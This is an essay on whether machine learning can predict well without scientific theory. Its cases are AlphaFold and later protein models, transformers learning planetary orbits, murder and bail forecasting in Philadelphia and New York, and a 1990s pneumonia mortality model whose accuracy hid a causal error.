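Wolfram, in *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than expert assessment* (2025), used language models to analyse short essays that British children had written at age 11. The essays predicted the children's cognitive ability and later education about as well as their teachers' assessments did, and better than genetic data. For education, at least, the limit on prediction seems to depend on what researchers measure, because an essay contains information that a questionnaire misses. Verhagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, turned Dutch register data into more than 100 million written life histories that a language model can read. They showed that such histories can be built for a whole country, as preparation for testing predictions later. Neither project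 repeated the Fragile Families tasks, so neither shows that anyone can now predict an eviction or a lost job years ahead much better than the teams could in 2020.

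## AlphaFold and whether a successful model can do without theory

AlphaFold 2 is a better test of step 1 than the models of flu and of children's lives, which were never accurate enough to show whether excellent prediction is possible without theory. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built this neural network to predict the shapes of proteins. The network predicted them accurately, and two of its creators later shared a Nobel Prize.

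A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years. By 2021 scientists had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins but knew the amino acid sequences of billions. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a blind contest in which teams predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

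Researchers had long tried to calculate protein shapes from the forces between atoms. According to *Starting at Go*, they gradually realized that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy, and by about 2010 they were turning to statistical methods inspired by biology. AlphaFold 2 does not simulate the steps by which a chain folds. A physical model of the forces corrects impossible bonds at the end, but this does not make the predictions more accurate. If "theory" meant only a causal account of folding, AlphaFold 2 would clearly support step 1.

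### Where biological knowledge entered

Theory in the broader sense entered first through the inputs. Different species have their own versions of many proteins, with somewhat different sequences but much the same shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too. The two therefore tend to vary together across species, even when they are far apart in the chain. AlphaFold 2 receives related sequences lined up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. DeepMind's team searched several large databases to find them, including a new one with 2.2 billion sequences. Accuracy fell substantially when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and having more than about 100 added little.

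When the shapes of related proteins are known, the network also receives a few of them as templates. Someone who knew nothing about evolution would have had little reason to supply either input.

The designers built geometry into the network as well. In any real object, the distances between three points *i*, *j* and *k* satisfy *d*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *d*(*i*, *k*) + *d*(*k*, *j*). If one amino acid is 4 ångströms from a second, and the second is 5 from a third, then the first and third can be at most 9 apart. AlphaFold 2 keeps a description of every pair of amino acids and revises it using the descriptions of the other two pairs in each triangle the pair forms with a third amino acid. This helps the network arrive at distances that fit together in a single shape, though it does not enforce the inequality.

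More geometry went into the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Its main part is roughly

loss = (1/*NM*) × Σₖ Σᵢ min(*d*ᵢₖ, *c*),

where *d*ᵢₖ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom *i* after one lines up the two shapes on amino acid *k*. The cap *c* limits the influence of very large errors, and *N* and *M* are the numbers of atoms and amino acids. A loss that compared only the distances between atoms could not distinguish a protein from its mirror image, because both have the same distances. This one can, and it is the main reason why AlphaFold 2 gives proteins the correct handedness. Late in training the team added a penalty for bonds with impossible geometry.

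AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over decades, and the CASP organisers compared its predictions with new experimental structures. Working out the positions of atoms from an X-ray pattern takes a good deal of physics and chemistry.

People supplied facts about geometry and evolution, but the network still learned most of the rules that connect sequence to shape. Jumper and colleagues note that it forms hydrogen bonds correctly although no part of the system scores them. The team also gave it no formula for how amino acids vary together, and instead trained it to fill in hidden parts of the alignments.

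### How much of this knowledge the predictions need

DeepMind could have left some of this out, and did so in its next version, AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. That version also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, note that it dropped several specialised parts, including the loss for the arrangement of atoms and the special handling of bonds. AlphaFold 3 also gives less weight to evolutionary data.

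AlphaFold still depends on alignments, which are sets of related protein sequences from other species. Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, ran AlphaFold 3 on 400 proteins with and without alignments and compared the predicted and true shapes by TM-score, on which 1 is a perfect match. The mean score fell from 0.94 with alignments to 0.54 without them. Including a few relatives with very different sequences prevented most of the damage to the network's internal representations. To use alignments at all, someone had to know that sequences from other species would help to reveal a protein's shape. A defender of step 1 could say that an alignment is just more data, which is partly right because nobody has to explain why a particular pair of amino acids varies together.

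Apple researchers went further in *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), building a protein model from general-purpose components that other developers use for text and images. The model doesn't use sequence alignments or AlphaFold 2's triangle updates. On one set of test proteins its mean TM-score was 0.837, close to AlphaFold 2's 0.863, but on harder proteins from CASP it scored 0.720 compared with AlphaFold 2's 0.845. Larger versions did better, which suggests that scale can make up for some of the missing protein-specific design.

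But SimpleFold relied on earlier work. Its largest version learned from about 160,000 experimental shapes and 8.6 million predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2. It also takes its description of each sequence from another network, already trained on a vast number of proteins. People also supplied the knowledge that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, by training the model on randomly rotated copies. SimpleFold is good evidence that a network with enough examples can do without biological knowledge built into its design, but it doesn't show that anyone could have obtained those examples without such knowledge.

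### Whether all learning from data needs theory

Andrews argues that no method could do without theory, because machine learning is a form of induction, or inference from a limited number of cases to new ones. The argument goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who pointed out that no number of past sunrises guarantees another. Some further assumption must connect observed cases to new ones. Even counting several events as instances of the same thing requires a concept of that thing. On this view, AlphaFold 2 succeeded because its designers used theory openly at every stage, from posing the problem to judging the results.

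Andrews contrasts AlphaFold with a popular way of plotting gene activity. Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of millions of cells. To plot the data, they reduce the thousands of numbers for each cell to a few dozen, then use t-SNE or UMAP to reduce those to two. On the resulting coloured map, clusters of dots look like types of cell. Users praise the procedure for needing little human input. In 2021 the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on data whose true shape they knew. The procedure made the shape unrecognisable and added groupings that did not exist.

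On a flat page, at most three points can all be equally far from one another, compared with four in three dimensions and fifty-one in fifty. A flat map of high-dimensional data must therefore distort some distances. Which distortions are acceptable depends on what the biologist wants to know, and Chari and Pachter recommend deciding this in advance.

Two chosen cases cannot show that theory explains the contrast between them. AlphaFold 2's designers could also check its predictions against known answers, whereas someone exploring unlabelled cells usually has none. That could explain much of the contrast, and checking predictions against held-out answers is what Breiman recommended.

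Andrews finds more general support in the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose a chemist has four substances, has tested A and B, and has found that both dissolve in water. One rule for predicting C and D is "the same as before", so both will dissolve. The opposite rule is that neither will. Four possibilities agree with everything the chemist has seen:

| What is true of C and D | Correct predictions by "same" | Correct predictions by "opposite" |
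|---|---|---|
| Both dissolve | 2 | 0 |
| Only C dissolves | 1 | 1 |
| Only D dissolves | 1 | 1 |
| Neither dissolves | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four possibilities are equally likely, the sensible rule does no better than the perverse one, and no other rule beats them. The theorems extend this result to learning methods in general. To do better than chance, the chemist has to consider some possibilities more likely than others. If the four substances are close relatives, the chemist might give the four rows chances of 40%, 25%, 25% and 10%. "Same" then gets 1.3 predictions right on average, and "opposite" gets 0.7. The advantage comes from a belief about the substances that the chemist did not get from the two tests.

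Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the theorems may matter little in practice, because real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence. A very short program can print a million ones, but a million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list itself. Nearly all possible sequences are like the coin tosses. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the 2ⁿ sequences of *n* bits can have such a program. An average over every possible world therefore consists almost entirely of worlds without patterns, where no method could learn anything. Real data usually have patterns, and a broad preference for simple ones, which neural networks seem to have, is often enough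 to find them.

This reply supports the modest version of step 1, since a preference for simplicity is not a theory of proteins. But preferring simplicity does not reliably identify causes. In the earlier example of the frail patients, "the drug kills" was a simpler explanation of the records than the true one.

The dispute is partly about the word "theory". If it covers every background assumption, Andrews is right that no learning is theory-free, but how much people must know about a subject to model it is still an open question. Andrews also denies that reliance on theory comes in degrees. That is hard to reconcile with the protein models, since SimpleFold plainly has less biology built into it than AlphaFold 2.

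Termine and colleagues draw finer distinctions. They compare machine learning with a standard model of epidemics, in which the number of infected people *I* changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − γ*I*,

where *S* is the number of people who can still catch the disease, *N* is the population, and β and γ are the rates of infection and of recovery or death. Every term has a biological meaning. In the full model nobody who recovers can catch the disease again, because the modellers assume immunity. Nobody could write such equations without some theory of infection. By contrast, an engineer can train the same kind of network on brain signals or on energy prices and adjust it by the same procedure. Termine and colleagues call this work "theory-indifferent", meaning that theory may help but is not necessary. They mention AlphaFold as an exception, a network whose designers did use the theory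 of the field.

They also hold that the finished model is "theory-infected", because biologists label their databases with biological concepts, and these influence what a model learns even if its engineer has never heard of them. Scientists also use theory explicitly when they want the model to do more than predict. For example, the builders of a program that identifies cancer-causing mutations compared its results with a standard catalogue of what genes do, so that biologists could judge whether it had learned anything sensible. This account fits SimpleFold well, because the model got most of its biology from its training examples.

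Other philosophers go further and accept that the method is theory-free, but they disagree about what follows. In the passages Andrews quotes, Florian Boge argues that a computer simulation begins with a conception of its target, while deep learning begins only with a conception of data. Boge concludes that a deep learning model is "conceptually too poor to provide an understanding of underlying mechanisms". Sanja Srećković, Andrea Berber and Nenad Filipović likewise hold that such models predict without the theory that would give their correlations a causal meaning. They expect science to change as prediction separates from explanation. Neither position gives much support to step 3, since both treat accurate prediction as less than knowledge of causes.

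Boon (2020), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, agrees that the learning process doesn't need to be given a theory but concludes that scientists remain indispensable. If Robert Boyle had given his measurements of gases to a machine, it could have predicted new ones without anyone stating a gas law. But someone still had to design the apparatus and decide what the readings meant. Even the statement that lead melts at about 327.5 °C depends on concepts such as temperature and melting point, and on judgements about which variations are errors. Andrews presents Boon as rejecting machine learning as a tool for "real science", but the passage quoted in support describes what scientific realists could say. Boon's own argument is that people need knowledge they can understand in order to design experiments and interventions. Boon also writes that data empty of theory would be a problem,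 which is close to Andrews's view.

### Whether accurate prediction produces theory

A defender of step 1 can accept that people supply some assumptions and still hope that the model will find the deeper theory by itself. Astronomy offers a precedent. Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits predicted the planets' positions very well, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of distance.

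Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would make the same progress. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. Then they trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on a planet. A network that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed only those examples to predict other forces correctly. But its predictions were inaccurate, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense. The formula also differed depending on which part of the data they examined. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for predicting paths but were of little use for other tasks.

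The result counts directly against step 3, but it does not show that networks cannot learn the law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design used by Vafa's team, which had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary starting code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together in space, and it had only partly learned this after training on 20 billion tokens, the units in which it receives its data. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

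To get from Kepler to Newton, they let the network see only the most recent positions. A rough formula for a planet's next position **r** shows why this helps:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)(Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path by the acceleration **a** that gravity causes. A network that is given a long stretch of orbit can continue the curve. One that is given only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, and Liu and colleagues found that forces then appeared in its internal representations. None of their changes refers to gravity, which supports the view that broad assumptions can be enough. But they chose the changes knowing which law they wanted the network to find, and a scientist in a new field would not know this.

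AlphaFold 3 shows a similar gap in drug design, where mistakes could have serious consequences. Drug designers need to know where a small molecule will attach to a protein. When they specify the binding site, AlphaFold 3 places more than 93% of molecules correctly in a standard test, compared with about 60% for a leading physics-based program. Masters and colleagues then altered the proteins. In one test they replaced all the amino acids around the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what holds the molecule in place. In another they filled the site with bulky amino acids. In a set of 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 left the molecule in the same position in more than half of those it had originally predicted correctly, even though basic chemistry implies that many of those molecules should no longer have fitted there.

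This looks like a hidden causal error. The model does very well on natural proteins, but it could badly mislead a chemist who relied on it to predict the effect of changing one. The physics-based program is less accurate on the standard test, but its predictions depend on the forces that such a change would alter.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) helps to explain when prediction is not enough. Richens and Everitt study an agent that makes decisions while conditions change. Its regret is the gap between how well it does and how well it could have done. They prove that an agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of how the data arise. If the agent always makes the best decision, the model is exact.

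The proof works by recovering the causal model from the agent's choices. In the earlier drug example, two hospitals had identical records, but the drug doubled deaths in one and halved them in the other. An agent that chose well even after the doctors changed their habits would withhold the drug in the first hospital and give it in the second, so an observer could tell from its choices what the drug did. With enough changes of this kind, an observer can reconstruct the rest of the causal model, and Richens and Everitt did so for an agent in a simulated example.

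The theorem gives the theory-free argument some support, because it allows for the possibility that a machine learns the causal model without anyone supplying it. But it also means that no agent can do well across all those changes without such a model. An ordinary held-out test includes none of these changes, so a high score on one does not show that a system has learned any causes.

Some methods aim to learn causes from data. In *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025) argue that the resulting models can play the role of theories. In one of their examples, researchers used a program to infer which genetic changes in tumours affect the activity of which genes, and then divided breast cancers into five groups with different mechanisms and outcomes. The kind of causal model that Norelli and colleagues discuss rests on the causal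 Markov condition, which states that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects can give further information about it. The program can learn which variables affect which, but someone has to decide that this condition is reasonable and that no important common cause is missing.

Termine and colleagues cite OpenAI's general-purpose GPT models as examples of systems that engineers build without the theory of any particular field. That may be true of the engineering, but the training text includes textbooks and papers that set out the theory of almost every field. It also contains people's beliefs about one another, including their prejudices, so leaving theory out of a model's design does not ensure that the model will be free of prejudice, as step 2 requires.

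## Parole and bail forecasts as decisions that may need only prediction

A parole board choosing whom to release may need to know only who is likely to reoffend, not why, whereas a chemist who alters a protein needs to know what the change will do. If accurate prediction without a causal theory is ever enough for a decision about a person, it should be enough for this one.

American parole boards have used statistical forecasts since the 1920s. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. He identified facts in their records that were associated with success on parole, such as steady work, gave each man a point for every favourable fact, and used the total as a forecast. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared simple formulas with the judgement of trained experts.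 In all but one, the formulas did at least as well as the experts, partly because a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time and a busy expert does not. Meehl's finding supports step 1, but it did not depend on large datasets or flexible models. The formulas were short, and people who knew the subject had chosen their inputs.

### Forecasting murder in Philadelphia

The statistician Richard Berk applied flexible models to the same task. Philadelphia's probation and parole department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer had 150 to 200 of them, too many to do much more than meet each one monthly. In 2006 the department's clients made up more than 22% of the people arrested for murder in the city and 16% of the murder victims. The department wanted to know which new clients were likely to kill, so it could concentrate its staff on them.

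Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, used more than 66,000 past cases and Breiman's random forest method to forecast whether prosecutors would charge a person with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. A random forest combines the votes of decision trees, in this case several hundred. Each tree is built from a random sample of the cases, and each split in it is chosen from only a few randomly selected variables.

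Berk has been blunt about his lack of interest in causes. "I'm not trying to explain criminal behavior, I'm trying to forecast it," he told Trey Popp for a 2017 profile in the *Pennsylvania Gazette*. He had gone further in The Atlantic's *Misfortune Teller* (2012), where he told Nadya Labi that he would use "sun spots or shoe size" if he could.

The Philadelphia model's inputs were facts that staff already had at intake and that earlier research had marked as potentially useful, so some criminology went into the model before it was trained. The most important inputs were the person's age, age at first contact with the adult courts, and number of earlier gun convictions. But the random forest also showed the risk of a homicide charge falling steeply between the ages of 18 and 30 and then staying level, which no theory had predicted with any precision.

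Berk's team tested the forest on 33,190 people whose records it had not used in training:

| | Later charged | Not charged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 | 2,340 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 | 30,850 |
| Total | 345 | 32,845 | 33,190 |

The forecasts were right for 93% of these people, but a rule that flagged nobody would have been right for 99%, because only about 1% faced charges. The forest's advantage is that it found 43% of the people who later faced charges. Only about 6% of the people it flagged faced charges, though that is still six times the base rate. Berk and colleagues report nearly eight in 100 and an eightfold improvement, apparently because they divided the correct flags by the false ones instead of by all the flags.

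The department's administrators judged that missing a future killer was about ten times as bad as flagging a harmless person, who would only receive closer supervision and more services. Berk's team therefore adjusted the random forest until it made roughly ten false alarms for every missed case.

That is different from minimising the weighted total of errors. If a missed case counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the forecasts in the table give a total of 10 × 198 + 2,193 = 4,173, while flagging nobody gives only 10 × 345 = 3,450. The forecasts give the lower total only if a missed case is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm (2,193/147). The administrators may well have thought it was, since they added that extra services might be a good idea anyway. But the ten-to-one setting flagged far more people than the department had the budget to supervise closely, so it moved to 2.5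 to one.

The comparison with older methods also shows little about how much the forest's flexibility added. Berk's team gave the same variables to logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs, and it flagged just two of the 30,000 people in the training data. But the team had adjusted the forest to allow more false alarms, and seems to have left the regression at its usual cut-off, which flags only people whose estimated risk is above 50%. With a base rate of 1%, hardly anyone has an estimated risk that high, and a lower cut-off would have flagged more people.

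Berk doesn't accept step 4. According to Popp, he warns that gaining accuracy means losing some fairness, and that citizens have to decide how much of each they want. Suppose two burglars have identical records, but one lives in Germantown, a Philadelphia neighbourhood where reoffending is more common. Using the address improves the forecast but penalises that man for where he lives. Berk asks people who would leave the address out how many more homicides they would accept in return.

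In Philadelphia, dropping such variables seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. Berk and colleagues found that removing race raised the forecasting error by only about 2%. The department left race and income out of the version it introduced in 2009 and removed postcodes in 2016, and its director said that the remaining criminal-justice data were sufficient for accurate predictions. But the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt told the Atlantic that a criminal record is itself a proxy for race wherever police are more likely to stop and arrest Black juveniles. Ellen Kurtz, the department's director of research, answered that nothing would be left if one removed everything correlated with race.

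### Umbrellas and rain dances

In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues made the general case for forecasts like these. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, but someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. They argued that economists had concentrated on causal questions and neglected prediction problems, which machine learning handles well.

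The distinction has a simple mathematical form. Let *X*₀ be the action, *Y* the outcome and π the payoff. The value of doing slightly more of the action is

dπ/d*X*₀ = ∂π/∂*X*₀ + (∂π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*₀).

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on *Y*, so estimating it requires predicting *Y*. The second term is the value the action has through its effect on *Y*, and estimating that requires causal knowledge. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so ∂*Y*/∂*X*₀ is zero and only the first term remains. A rain dance could be useful only by bringing rain, so only the second term remains.

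Their worked example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation relieves pain for as long as the patient lives, but recovery takes months, so it is futile for someone who will soon die. Kleinberg and colleagues took 98,090 Medicare patients who had the operation in 2010 and trained a model on two-thirds of them, using 3,305 variables from earlier medical claims. On average 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest, 43.5% did. (The text of the paper gives 56%, but the lower figure, from its table, fits the statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all the futile operations.)

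They estimated that giving the riskiest 10% of operations to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived to benefit, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. The model's predictions don't settle whether that trade-off is acceptable.

The example also relies on more causal knowledge than the word "prediction" suggests. Doctors already knew that the operation relieves pain. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, which would have made the problem partly a rain dance. Setting ∂*Y*/∂*X*₀ to zero is a causal claim, though a modest and well-supported one. They showed that a decision-maker who already has this small piece of theory may not need more, such as an account of why some patients die sooner.

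Philadelphia's murder forecasts fit the umbrella model less well. The department wanted to prevent killings, and a forecast of who is likely to kill cannot show whether therapy or frequent meetings would do that. Berk and colleagues acknowledged this and called for a randomised trial. The department did run a trial with people at low forecast risk, randomly assigning about 1,600 of them to either the usual monthly meetings or a meeting every six months. Over the next year the two groups reoffended at about the same rate, which the forecast alone could not have shown. An officer could therefore safely supervise 400 such people instead of 150.

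### The New York bail study

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. In New York City, the decision depends on whether the judge expects the defendant to fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). This is close to a pure umbrella problem. Jail stops defendants from skipping court, so the judge needs to predict who would skip it if released.

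*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec, compared the city's judges with a model, using 758,027 decisions from 2008 to 2013. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, which are built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Its inputs included the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex.

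The judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed court. They often treated very risky defendants as safe. They released almost half of the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released then failed to appear. In a simulation, choosing whom to jail by predicted risk cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed appearances. The published summary calls these changes in crime, but "crime" in the main simulation means failing to appear. Arrests for new offences, including violent ones, also fell.

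The summary adds that these gains are possible "while simultaneously reducing racial disparities", but this does not support step 4, because accuracy alone did not reduce the disparities. When the model simply ranked everyone by risk, the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed rose slightly, from 89% to 90%. The disparities fell when the researchers added a rule that the release rate must be the same for every group. The better forecast made that rule easier to meet, since missed appearances still fell by 23%.

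Producing all these figures required overcoming the selective labels problem, which an ordinary held-out test would have hidden. The records show whether a defendant missed court only if a judge released that defendant. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve. If *R* = 1 means the judge released the defendant, the records give P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *R* = 1), but anyone who wants to release different people also needs P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *R* = 0). The two can differ for the same reason that the hospital's records were misleading about the drug in the earlier example. A judge may see something in the courtroom that nobody writes down, such as a defendant openly threatening to flee.

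The researchers' best answer uses the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient one releases 900 people, of whom 180 miss court. The strict one releases 800, of whom 150 miss court. The model then chooses 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. The lenient judge released all 100, so the researchers can look up whether each one missed court instead of guessing. If 50 of them did, jailing all 100 would leave 800 people free and 130 missed appearances, 20 fewer than under the strict judge.

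The method assumes that cases reach judges more or less at random, which court schedules in New York roughly ensured. It also assumes that lenient judges are no better than the others at using what they see in the courtroom. Under these assumptions, the model beat the stricter judges.

However, this comparison only adds people to the jailed group. The figures of 24.7% and 41.9% come from a simulation that also frees some people whom judges jailed. The researchers had to estimate what those people would have done, and assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. When the researchers repeated the calculation assuming that the jailed defendants were riskier than their records implied, the gains shrank but did not disappear. The result still depends on the assumption that judges' unrecorded impressions do not identify risky defendants much better than the second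 calculation allowed for.

Other evidence suggests that those impressions often make judges' decisions worse. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, and its choices were better than the judges' actual ones, much as Meehl would have expected. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same number of New York decisions, allowing for differences in how judges weigh jail against missed appearances. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that at least 32% of the judges still made decisions inconsistent with choosing the best option by their own standards.

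### Objections to deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that systems of this kind tend to fail by their developers' own standards. They list seven recurring flaws:

- A good prediction need not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome in the data may not be the one that people care about.
- Conditions change after training.
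- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- A model may work less well for some groups.
- People have little chance to contest the result.
- People may alter their behaviour to suit the model.

Because these flaws are common, Wang and colleagues would require developers to show that a system avoids them before anyone uses it. The bail study is a difficult test of this view because its researchers took more care than most vendors do.

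The difficulty of prediction matters least in bail decisions, because a judge has to forecast with or without a model. It is a serious problem for a school, which could choose not to forecast which children will fail, and the Fragile Families contest showed how poor such forecasts can be. The fair comparison for a bail model is with the judge, and the model forecast better than judges did despite being wrong about many individuals.

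The choice of outcome causes more trouble. Failure to appear suits the New York rule well, since courts record it reliably, but it counts a defendant who forgot the date the same as one who fled the state. Arrest is a worse outcome to predict. David Rudovsky, a civil-rights lawyer, told Popp that police arrest Black youths for drugs more often because of where the police are, not because those youths use drugs more. Berk answers that one can run the model with either arrests or convictions, and that "arrests predict better". That doesn't answer the objection, because if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, past arrests there will predict future arrests there very well, and a model that learns where the police go will score better on a held-out test that also counts arrests.

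*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes a recent model that uses convictions instead, so that wrongful arrests do not count as reoffending. Its developers accept that this misses crimes that never lead to a conviction. Homicide charges, which were used in Philadelphia, are less open to police discretion. But fewer than half of the city's murders seemed to lead to an arrest, so some people the forest classified as harmless may have killed someone.

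The strongest of the seven objections is that predicting a defendant's risk is not enough to decide what to do about it. The bail simulation considers two options, jail and release. If a text message would get a forgetful defendant to court, the court needs to know the effect of the message, which it can't learn from the defendant's risk without one. The highest-risk people might be the easiest to help or the hardest. Jail can also make people lose their jobs and may make them more likely to offend later, and the simulation counts neither harm. So the study shows that if the city is going to jail a certain number of people, a model can choose them better than judges can. It does not show whether jail is the right response to their risk, which depends on the effects of jail and its alternatives.

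New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies in 2020, so judges now decide about a different mix of people from those in the 2008–13 records. A model trained on the old decisions would need new tests before anyone relied on it.

How easily a defendant can contest a decision depends largely on the model's form. A forecast made by hundreds of decision trees is hard to challenge. Berk opposes secret code and offers to go through his own line by line with anyone who asks, unlike the company that makes COMPAS. A simpler remedy is a points system like Burgess's. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting failure to appear that selects a few features, fits a regression and rounds the weights to whole numbers. A lawyer could check such a score by hand and point out a wrong entry, but that would not help a client who objects to being judged by what other people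 with similar records have done.

### What happened when officials saw the forecasts

A simulation assumes that somebody follows the model. In practice, judges and parole boards receive a forecast and then decide for themselves.

Pennsylvania's parole board started to receive random-forest forecasts in 2012. Some forecasts were not ready in time for the prisoner's interview, mostly for reasons unrelated to the prisoner, so *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) compared decisions made with and without them. Among 14,283 prisoners it was considering for the first time, the board released 62% when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one.

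The forecasts had a larger effect on who got out. Among prisoners serving time for non-violent offences, the release rate for those predicted with high confidence to commit a violent crime was 54% when the board could not see the forecast and 39% when it could. For those predicted with high confidence to stay out of trouble, the rate barely changed, from 70% to 73%. Among prisoners convicted of violence, high-confidence forecasts made almost no difference. Berk also found that, on balance, the forecasts reduced re-arrests for both violent and non-violent crimes. This evidence comes from real decisions, though Berk had built the system he was evaluating, and the data came from the months when the board was still learning to use it.

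A newer result from Wisconsin is less favourable to risk scores. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose 2025 work is the subject of D'Amour's commentary, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County in which a judge saw a risk score for only some defendants. Randomisation avoids much of the selective labels problem. In an invented example, each half of the trial has 1,000 cases and the judge releases 700 people in each. Of those released, 560 behave well without the score and 580 with it. Nobody knows how many of the 300 jailed defendants in either half would have behaved well if released. But random assignment made the halves similar, so about the same number of defendants in each would behave well if released, and the judge with the score must have needlessly jailed about 20 fewer of them.

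In the Dane County trial, the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that relying on the score alone, or on a large language model alone, would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. The Dane County score was a short points formula, weaker than the New York model, so the trial doesn't overturn the bail study. But it shows that Meehl's general finding is not enough to justify using a particular score in a particular court.

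## A pneumonia model whose accuracy hid a causal error

A court can use a forecast of who will miss a hearing without studying causes, because everyone already knows that jailing a defendant prevents a missed hearing. A hospital deciding which pneumonia patients to admit has a harder problem, because its records of past deaths partly reflect the care its doctors gave.

In the 1990s, American researchers wanted to identify people with pneumonia who could safely recover at home, which is cheaper than a hospital stay and usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. Each record contained 46 facts about the patient on arrival, such as age, existing illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died.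 The researchers built the models from 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

All eight models did well. Of the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of one another. More records of the same kind would hardly have helped, since the neural network's errors stopped falling noticeably after about 3,000 training cases.

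*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to these patients almost twenty years later. It gives logistic regression an AUC of 0.843 and says the best neural network had scored about 0.02 higher. It also mentions a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, on a second dataset. Those figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 other patients and counted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. Part of that gap may be an artifact of the method. Logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases but only 0.774 with 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables.

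The neural network was a strong candidate for a clinical trial, but the team decided not to use it. Another method, which produced readable if-then rules, had learned from one of the datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because doctors considered these patients so vulnerable that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below the average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. None of the 46 variables recorded intensive care, so nobody could have discovered its effect from the models' data.

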